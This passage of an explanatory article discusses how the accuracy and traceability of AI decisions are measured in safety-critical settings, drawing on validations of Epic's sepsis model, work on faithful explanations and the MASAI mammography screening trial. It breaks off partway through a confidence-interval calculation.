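# Accuracy and traceability of AI decisions in safety-critical assessment

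## What accuracy and traceability mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help make judgements that clinicians, engineers and drivers used to make alone. Some check patient records for early signs of disease, some help engineers work out how a chemical plant might fail, and some control when a car brakes. People who buy, regulate or rely on these systems want both accuracy and traceability, and a system can have one without the other. Accuracy means that the system's answers match what happens in the world, and traceability means that a person can follow and check how the system reached each answer.

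A safety-critical assessment is a judgement on which people's physical safety depends. For example, sepsis alert software reads a patient's pulse, temperature and blood results, computes the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and calls a nurse if the risk passes a set level. In a plant hazard study, engineers go through a design pipe by pipe and ask what would happen if a flow stopped or a pressure rose. A vehicle's braking decision takes a fraction of a second and depends on whether the shape ahead is a person. These assessments differ in how soon they can be checked. The sepsis patient's condition usually becomes clear within days and the pedestrian's position within moments, but thirty years without an explosion at a plant does not prove that a hazard the engineers identified was imaginary.

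### Accuracy and its measures

Accuracy is how closely a system's answers match what is true or turns out to be true. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an international standard that defines it as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". The second half of that phrase matters because evaluators can only compare a system's answers with something they have agreed to treat as right, called the reference standard. For a suspicious scan, the reference standard may be a biopsy. For a braking camera, it may be the outlines that people have drawn around pedestrians in recorded video, and for a hazard study it is often just the judgment of other experts.

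The choice affects the result. If a panel of doctors overlooks sepsis in five patients whom the software flagged, the evaluation will count five false alarms where the software was right. Partly for this reason, STARD 2015, a reporting checklist for diagnostic studies, covers the definitions of both the reference test and the test under study, as *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* notes.

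Once evaluators have fixed the reference standard, every yes-or-no answer falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 (hits) | 95 (false alarms) | 135 |
| No alert | 10 (misses) | 855 (correct silences) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. Here, 40 of the 135 flagged patients have sepsis, or about 30%.

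Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. In a hospital with only 10 septic patients per 1,000, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 hits and 99 false alarms, and the value would drop to about 7%. The share of correct answers is even less informative. It is 89.5% in the table, but a system that never raised an alert would reach 95% on the same patients.

Most systems compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alarms. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models for cancer doctors, describes this trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing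 and 1 is perfect. For example, two septic patients might score 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without sepsis might score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The septic patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* points out that AUROC conveys neither positive predictive value nor performance at the threshold a clinic would use, and that a good AUROC can hide serious weaknesses when outcomes are rare. AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them will have it. If every stated probability were halved, the ranking of patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but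 there would be about 20 cases among 100 patients whose stated risk was 10%. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* warns that a model moved to a new setting may rank patients well but give poor probabilities.

Such moves are the reason for external validation, which tests a finished model on data from places or times not used to build it. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a systematic review of sepsis prediction after major abdominal surgery, distinguishes results on a model's development data from externally validated ones.

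None of these measures shows how bad each kind of error is. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) gives the example of a driving metric that tolerates mistaking a car for a pedestrian but not the reverse. Somebody has to decide which errors to tolerate by judging the harm they could cause.

### Traces and logs

Traceability means that a person can follow each decision back through the steps and evidence that led to it. A trace is what the system gives that person to follow for one decision. It may be a list of the rules the system applied, a sum of points, a heatmap over an image, or written reasoning, such as the chain of thought that a language model writes before its answer. The heatmap is produced by feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs.

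A log records inputs, model version, intermediate outputs and actions, but it need not contain any reasons. An entry for the sepsis software might list the time (03:10), pulse (118), model version (4.2), score (0.72), threshold (0.60) and the name of the nurse who received the alert. An investigator can use that entry to establish what happened and perhaps rerun the model, but not to learn why the inputs produced a score of 0.72 rather than 0.35. Logs are still valuable, and some laws require them.

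NIST makes a similar distinction. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability can answer "how" it made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why". A log helps answer the first question, while a trace has to address the other two. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for assessors of AI applications, also gives auditability its own heading, separate from transparency towards users and towards experts.

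A system can be accurate without being traceable. For example, a program might read 1,000 mammograms and agree with the later biopsy or follow-up in 970 cases, but return only a single line for each image, such as "malignant, 0.91" or "benign, 0.04". It may well be the most accurate reader of mammograms at the hospital, but a radiologist who disagrees with it about a patient has no record of how it reached its result.

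A decision can also be traceable but wrong. Suppose a rule-based program for hazard studies reports that a tank cannot burst and prints all its steps: the pump can deliver up to 14 bar, the tank withstands 10 bar, and the relief valve opens at 6 bar, so overpressure cannot occur. Any engineer can follow these steps, but the conclusion is false. A maintenance crew has left the hand-operated valve between the tank and the relief valve closed, and the program has no rule about that valve. The trace can still help an engineer who knows the plant notice the omission, but only if they read the steps with the plant in mind.

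### How a deep neural network reaches an answer

Many of the most accurate systems for images and language are deep neural networks, and these make traceability hard. A deep neural network is a model of many layers of simple numerical units whose behaviour comes from training and not from written rules. In a braking system, the camera image reaches the network as a grid of numbers for the brightness of each dot. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

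output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

With inputs of 0.8 and 0.2, weights of 1.5 and −2.0 and a constant of −0.1, the sum is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.1, so the unit passes on 0.7. Units in the next layer take outputs like this one as inputs. The last of many layers produces a score, say 0.93 for "pedestrian", and ordinary code compares it with a threshold and applies the brakes if the score is higher.

Training software sets the weights; engineers don't choose them by hand. Engineers collect images, people label them, and a formula called the loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label. The software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces this difference and repeats the process over the dataset many times. Engineers also change the layout of the layers, test again and keep what works, which Aravantinos and Diehl describe as trial and error.

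An engineer could print every multiplication behind the 0.93. The printout would run to millions of lines, but none would be labelled "legs" or "stepping off the kerb", because training never required any single unit to represent such a thing. Whatever in the network corresponds to a leg may be spread over thousands of weights that also help it recognise lamp posts. In a rule-based program, a person put the condition into words before writing the code, so those words can be recovered. For a network, researchers have to work out afterwards whether any description in human terms fits the numbers, and how well.

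*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study written to advise Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, observes that one cannot "walk through" an AI system's decision as one can with traditional software. It also distinguishes knowing why a product took an action from knowing the product well enough to predict what it will do on a given input. In theory, testing every possible input would supply the predictions without the reasons. The study judged neither kind of understanding feasible for most commercial AI products at the time.

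### Requirements traceability and where it stops

Engineers used the word "traceability" long before they worried about neural networks, but with a different meaning. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), a collection of workshop papers, counts a 1994 study of industrial practitioners by Olly Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein among the field's founding works. Requirements traceability links each requirement for a system to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. These links concern the program as a whole and exist before it has made any decision, so a program could have perfect links and still give the nurse at 03:10 no reason for its alert.

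The simplest link is a comment, such as the label REQ_123 written above the function that fulfils requirement 123. Engineers must first refine broad requirements into low-level ones, which under the aviation software standard DO-178C must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. The links should run in both directions so that engineers can find code without a requirement, which may introduce unwanted behaviour, and requirements without code, which somebody has often forgotten. The links seem to be worth the effort. Antoniol and colleagues include Patrick Mäder's summary of an experiment in which 71 people carried out real programming tasks, half of the tasks with links and half without. With links, participants worked on average 24% faster and created 50% more correct solutions.

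Neural networks break the traceability between requirements and code. An engineer can link the requirement that a car shall stop for crossing pedestrians to the image-recognition component, but not to a specific function inside it. The handwritten code only sets out the layers. The network distinguishes a pedestrian from a post using its weights, which are values in memory, and no weight or group of weights corresponds to that requirement alone. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that the problem is more fundamental than missing labels, because engineers use a network precisely when nobody has managed to refine "recognise pedestrians" into low-level requirements. If engineers could do that, they could program the solution by hand and would not need a network.

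In the workshop collection, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán list three other places where the links could end: a "safety cage" around the opaque component, a human-interpretable model of the network, or the training examples, such as a million images of crossing pedestrians. Aravantinos and Diehl develop the third option. They would split a broad requirement such as "urban" into finer situations, such as "roundabout" or "one-way street", and link each image to one of them. They would also link every version of the network to its predecessor and to a measured improvement. These links document what engineers did and can expose gaps in the data. An anonymous reviewer for the SAFECOMP conference, which rejected the paper, objected that the links to the data give no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its requirement, which seems right. An accident investigator also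 couldn't use any of these links to find out why the car failed to brake in a particular accident.

### Faithful and plausible traces

An investigator needs a trace of the decision itself and has to know whether to believe it. Faithfulness is how closely a trace matches the computation that produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the trace is to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave this distinction its usual form in natural language processing research. One of its examples is a system with an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to produce text about the model's decisions. The text will sound like a human explanation because the component learned to imitate such explanations, but nothing ensures that it reflects the model's computation.

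Faithfulness is also separate from being right about the world. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's definition that a faithful explanation describes the model's decision process, which is not the same as a correct argument for the task. Suppose a network labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" because of a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its images. A trace that points to the marker is faithful, although any radiologist will find it absurd. If the trace instead mentions a shadow in the lower left lung, it is plausible but unfaithful, even if the shadow is there and the patient does have pneumonia. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, draw the same distinction between "decision accuracy" and "explanation accuracy". They add that a short explanation for a lay reader may have to omit detail needed for a full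 account of the process.

A trace is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst kind in that situation. Readers cannot detect the problem by examining the explanation more closely. Anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one, so asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

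Better human performance is also weak evidence that a trace is faithful. In another of their thought experiments, a heatmap over a text highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though the highlights never reflect the model's computation. A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model. For instance, a tester can delete the inputs that a trace marks as decisive and check whether the model's answer changes.

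Jacovi and Goldberg extend this demand to models whose makers call them interpretable by design, because they treat that description as a claim that needs verifying. They also expect no method to pass perfectly. A trace that a person can understand only approximates the computation and loses information, so the two will diverge for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful a trace is for a given task and range of inputs. By that standard, a method could be faithful enough for a braking camera's daytime images but not for its night images, so evaluators would have to test the two separately.

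## Comparing a model's answers with recorded outcomes

Accuracy is easier to test than faithfulness, because evaluators need only a model's answers and a record of what happened afterwards, which hospitals already keep. In a retrospective validation, researchers compare the scores a model gave past patients with those patients' outcomes. The results depend heavily on how researchers make this comparison, as tests of the Epic Sepsis Model illustrate. The model runs inside the electronic health record software that Epic Systems supplies to a large share of US hospitals. Independent teams have tested its two versions and reported AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94.

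### The steps of a validation

Researchers first choose the cases. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations in the University of Michigan's academic health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had built the model on data from three other organisations, so this was an external validation. The sample also kept the natural mix of patients with and without sepsis. If the team had picked 1,000 patients with sepsis and 1,000 without, the share of correct alarms would have looked far higher than on a real ward.

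Researchers then define the outcome, ideally before anybody looks at the scores. The Michigan team counted a hospitalisation as involving sepsis if it met either the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or a second set of criteria, which required a diagnostic code accompanied by two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By that definition, 2,552 hospitalisations, or about 7%, involved sepsis.

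The model's weights must then stay fixed, because adjusting them after seeing the outcomes would fit the model to the test. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had fixed weights, but hospitals train the second version on their own patients, so they need to keep training and test patients separate. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version on about 250,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) from January to May 2023 and tested it on encounters from March to August 2024.

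The sepsis prediction model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so researchers evaluating it must decide which scores to count. Many keep only the highest score before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, before they went home. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of counting on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. With one score per hospitalisation, the newer version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. When the team instead took a score every hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alarms for every correct one.

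Tuttle and colleagues attribute the gap to the one-score method's use of hindsight. For patients with sepsis, it covers only the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. The model also had little time to raise false alarms about patients without sepsis, whose median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Nurses receive alarms one at a time, so the hourly figures are closer to their experience, but those figures depend on the researchers' choice of an eight-hour window.

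The comparison itself is the simplest step. The researchers set a threshold, count the hits, misses and false alarms, and compute the rates.

### What the 2021 study found

The Michigan team measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. That leaves 843 hits and 6,128 false alarms, which gives a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Applied to 1,000 admissions, the same rates look like this:

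| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

About seven out of eight alarms are false, and the model's low sensitivity is only part of the reason. A model that caught all 66 cases but still raised false alarms for about 17% of the other patients would produce 225 alarms, of which 159 (71%) would be false. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 14 to 1, so even a fairly low error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. Patients the model doesn't flag are only slightly less likely to have sepsis than patients overall (5.4% of the 819 unflagged patients have it, compared with 6.6% of all patients).

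Many of the model's hits were also of limited use. Wong, Otles and colleagues report that, of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's objection that the team had set a low alert threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. The low threshold doesn't explain the result, because a higher one would have missed even more patients and the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the threshold of 6 was the hospital's own setting and lay within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

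### The newer version

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), at the New York hospital group Northwell Health, later combined published tests of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. They found three eligible studies of the sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients, and calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65. AUROCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average describes few of them well. Two of the studies came from Michigan and covered overlapping dates, so the pooled figure probably counts many hospitalisations twice. The third covered nine hospitals, and the model did worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

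TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports Epic's reply that the studies in the meta-analysis had largely tested its first-generation models. This is true of the three sepsis studies, which all used data from before Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. But the old results still matter to many hospitals, because more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

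Epic's reply also pointed to a large test of the second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, collected scores from 227,091 encounters at four US health systems as the model ran in normal use. The new version consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and every site had adjusted it to its own past patients. The team chose a threshold at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

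| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients and with the same definition of sepsis. This is a fairer comparison than the one between Michigan's new AUROC of 0.82 and the 0.63 from 2021, because those two studies defined sepsis differently.

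Most alarms were still false at every site. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a larger share of alarms was correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds also varied so much that a hospital could not safely copy another's setting. The 60% figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of care when there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis encounters at Michigan. If they are counted as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

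Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a patient for a period such as eight hours, to reduce the burden on staff. They note that this cannot make the alerts more accurate and may make them less accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC of their hourly readings dropped from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had suppressed the useful alarms closer to onset. Their hospitals ran the model without adjusting it locally, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere.

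### How a high AUROC can go with many false alarms

Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University, also ranks patients well. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four sites in a community health system and measured AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960, but areas under the precision-recall curve of only 0.177 to 0.252.

Precision means positive predictive value, and recall means sensitivity. Researchers draw the precision-recall curve by lowering the threshold step by step and plotting precision against recall. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on any group of patients, but its precision-recall area equals the share of patients who have the condition. If 2% of patients have sepsis, guessing gives an area of 0.02, and a model with an area of 0.2 scores ten times higher.

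Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients have sepsis and that a model has an AUROC of 0.95. On average, a patient with sepsis scores higher than 95% of the 9,800 patients without it. The other 5% are 490 people, more than twice the number with sepsis. A nurse who works down the list from the highest score will therefore see many patients without sepsis. The AUROC is high because 490 is a small fraction of 9,800, but precision depends on how many patients without sepsis are flagged relative to the few who have it.

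Valan and colleagues conclude that the model performed strongly and generalised well to new sites. The AUROCs support this conclusion for ranking patients, but a hospital deciding how many nurses it needs to answer alarms would learn more from the precision at its intended threshold. Randomised trials are needed to determine whether the alarms help patients.

### Disputed definitions of the outcome

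All these figures depend on the records correctly showing who had sepsis. No single laboratory test can establish this, and hospitals, researchers and regulators use different definitions. The Michigan researchers and Epic disagreed in 2021 about how to define sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, told reporters that Epic's model drew on all cases billed as sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as accepting that Epic's analysis was not wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

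Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition of sepsis matters. They ran one frozen copy of Epic's sepsis model, version 2, on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals and compared the same scores with outcomes under three definitions. All three require organ dysfunction. Sepsis-3, common in research, also requires a suspected infection, which researchers recognise by orders for cultures and antibiotics. SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, also requires signs of inflammation. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event also requires a culture and sustained antibiotic treatment.

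| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model's scores are the same in every row, but the number of cases more than doubles from SEP-1 to Sepsis-3. The model ranks patients best under SEP-1 and has the highest average precision under Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more people as cases. The median time from arrival to sepsis onset also ranges from 1.7 to 5.8 hours depending on the definition, so an alarm that counts as an early warning under one definition could be too late under another. A vendor could choose the most flattering row without misreporting anything, and two studies that use different definitions cannot show which of their models is better.

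### Scores that rise because treatment has begun

A model can also appear to predict sepsis when its score only reflects what clinicians already suspect. A doctor who suspects an infection orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and these orders enter the patient's record and raise the model's score. An hour later, laboratory results show that the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. This counts as a successful prediction in the validation, although the doctor ordered treatment before the score rose.

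Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the first Epic version's accuracy arose this way. They repeated the evaluation on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, of which 3,766 involved sepsis, using fewer scores each time. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor oxygen supply to the tissues) before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

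| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was not useful for identifying patients whom clinicians had not yet noticed. This explanation is plausible because the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. But the records also contained fewer orders at the earlier point, so some of the drop may have occurred because the model had less information.

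The second version loses less accuracy when later scores are excluded. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROCs fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before cultures or before intravenous antibiotics, and they conclude that treatment did not significantly inflate the model's performance. However, when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The model may therefore still depend partly on clinicians' suspicion, at least for ranking patients.

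Live alerts can also create the reverse problem, making a model look more accurate than it is. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the alarm then appears correct in the record. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their figures, since their hospitals were acting on the alerts. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing clinicians the scores.

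### Patients whom nobody tested

Records contain outcomes only for patients whom somebody examined. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if they had a culture and received antibiotics, so Wong, Currey and colleagues could not count untreated patients with sepsis, for whom an alarm would have been most valuable.

Suppose that 100 patients have sepsis and doctors test and treat 80 of them. The model flags 56 of the 80, but only 4 of the other 20, whose symptoms are less typical. The evaluation reports a sensitivity of 56/80, or 70%, but the true figure is 60/100, or 60%. The evaluation also counts the four correct alarms about untreated patients as false, so the same gap in the records can raise measured sensitivity and lower measured precision.

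Figures from Mass General Brigham suggest how many sepsis cases recorded outcomes might miss. Of 135,163 emergency visits that ended without admission, 374 met Sepsis-3 and 6 met the Adult Sepsis Event definition. Most of the patients who weren't admitted surely didn't have sepsis. But a definition that requires sustained antibiotic treatment can hardly ever identify a patient whom a doctor wrongly sent home, so an evaluation that uses it cannot show whether the model would have caught the mistake. A better estimate requires outcome data that doesn't depend on clinicians' suspicion, such as follow-up of a random sample of unflagged patients or expert review of their records.

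### Changes over time

A validation shows how a model performed during the period its data come from. The patients in the 2021 study had all left hospital before COVID-19 appeared. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. One possible cause is dataset shift, a loss of performance when the mix of patients changes. COVID-19 causes fever, fast breathing and low oxygen, which also occur in sepsis. But a count of alerts cannot prove that accuracy fell. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the additional alerts may have been justified.

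A hospital has to keep comparing scores with outcomes to tell the two explanations apart. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC and precision-recall area for each week of their study and detected no drift. Their data covered less than six months of 2024, with no new epidemic or major change in treatment, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform over several years. Changes in staff habits can also affect performance. If clinicians start ordering lactate tests for more patients, an order becomes a weaker sign of sepsis, even though neither the disease nor the model has changed.

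### How many cases are enough

Even with a sound definition and stable conditions, a test on too few cases proves little. The clearest example is a system that makes no mistakes at all in its test. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

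(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 cases without a failure, evaluators can claim only that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. A system just under that limit would still fail nearly 1,000 times in a million decisions. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, evaluators would need about three million cases without a failure. A single failure would weaken either claim considerably. In 3,000 cases, it would raise the upper bound from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

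The n in this formula is the number of cases in which the failure could have happened. A sepsis model can only miss patients who have sepsis, so only those patients count toward n when estimating its miss rate. In the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, 3.3% of encounters involved sepsis. At that rate, a hospital would need about 91,000 encounters to collect 3,000 sepsis cases, and the model would have to miss none of them to show a miss rate below 0.1%. The model missed 40% of cases at the chosen thresholds, so its miss rate is currently far above that level.

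The cases also have to be independent. The median Michigan patient in that study received 93 scores, but repeated readings of one person are not separate tests. Dutta and colleagues allowed for this by treating each encounter as a unit when they calculated margins of error and by accounting for patients who came more than once. Despite the large total, some groups had very few cases. Among 2,268 encounters with patients recorded as multiracial or of another race, only 10 met the SEP-1 definition, and the 95% interval for the precision-recall area ran from 0.02 to 0.17.

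## Randomised trials of assessment with AI

Even a large comparison with past records doesn't show how people respond to a system's answers. A correct sepsis alert doesn't help a patient if the nurse has learned to ignore alerts. Researchers can randomly assign people to be assessed with or without the system, follow both groups, and compare the results. This comparison includes the effects of staff reactions, both good and bad.

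AI for breast screening has been studied both retrospectively and in randomised trials. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms (breast X-rays) of 429 Swedish women whose cancers were diagnosed after a clear screening result. They checked how high the system scored each scan and whether it located the cancer. This kind of study can count the cancers that software might have caught, but it can't show how often radiologists would have accepted the software's findings. This one also couldn't measure false alarms, because every woman in the sample had cancer.

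Randomisation in a trial makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. A difference in their results must therefore come from how staff read the scans or from chance, and statistical analysis can estimate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce.

### How the MASAI trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran within Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four sites in the southwest took part. Once a woman's images were in the hospital archive, software assigned her at random to standard double reading or to reading with AI. Neither the woman nor the staff who took her images knew which group she was in. The radiologists knew, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they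 would read.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that used Transpara, a deep neural network made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale its makers had set so that about a tenth of scans would get each score. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. On scans that scored 8 or higher, the system also marked suspicious spots and scored each one from 1 to 98.

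Radiologists could see the overall score from the start but were told to switch on the marks only at the end of their own reading. The riskiest 1% or so of scans carried an extra flag, and radiologists were to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists still made the decision and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. When the software failed to analyse a scan, which happened 342 times, the woman got standard reading but still counted in the AI group, because such failures are part of using the system.

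| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear result | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in detection runs from 9% to 51%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

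### Why the later cancers matter

Finding more cancers can lead to needless treatment, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers in the AI group were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early lesions than the other group. These results make widespread overdiagnosis less likely but do not rule it out.

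A detection count also leaves out missed cancers. Women with a clear result don't get a biopsy, so nobody knows at screening which of them have cancer. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last scheduled round. Some are tumours that the readers overlooked, and others have grown since the scan. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The Straits Times (*AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*) that researchers use this rate as a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to count.

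*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

### "Not worse" and "better"

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new method could be and still be acceptable, then test whether they can rule out a larger difference. The MASAI team set this margin at 20%, so the AI group's interval cancer rate could be up to 1.20 times the standard rate. At a standard rate of 1.76 per 1,000, that would mean about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. The team calculated that they needed 100,000 participants to test this.

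The observed ratio was 1.55/1.76, or 0.88. Its uncertainty comes almost entirely from the small numbers of interval cancers, and a standard approximation reproduces the published interval:

standard error of ln(ratio) ≈ √(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.1515

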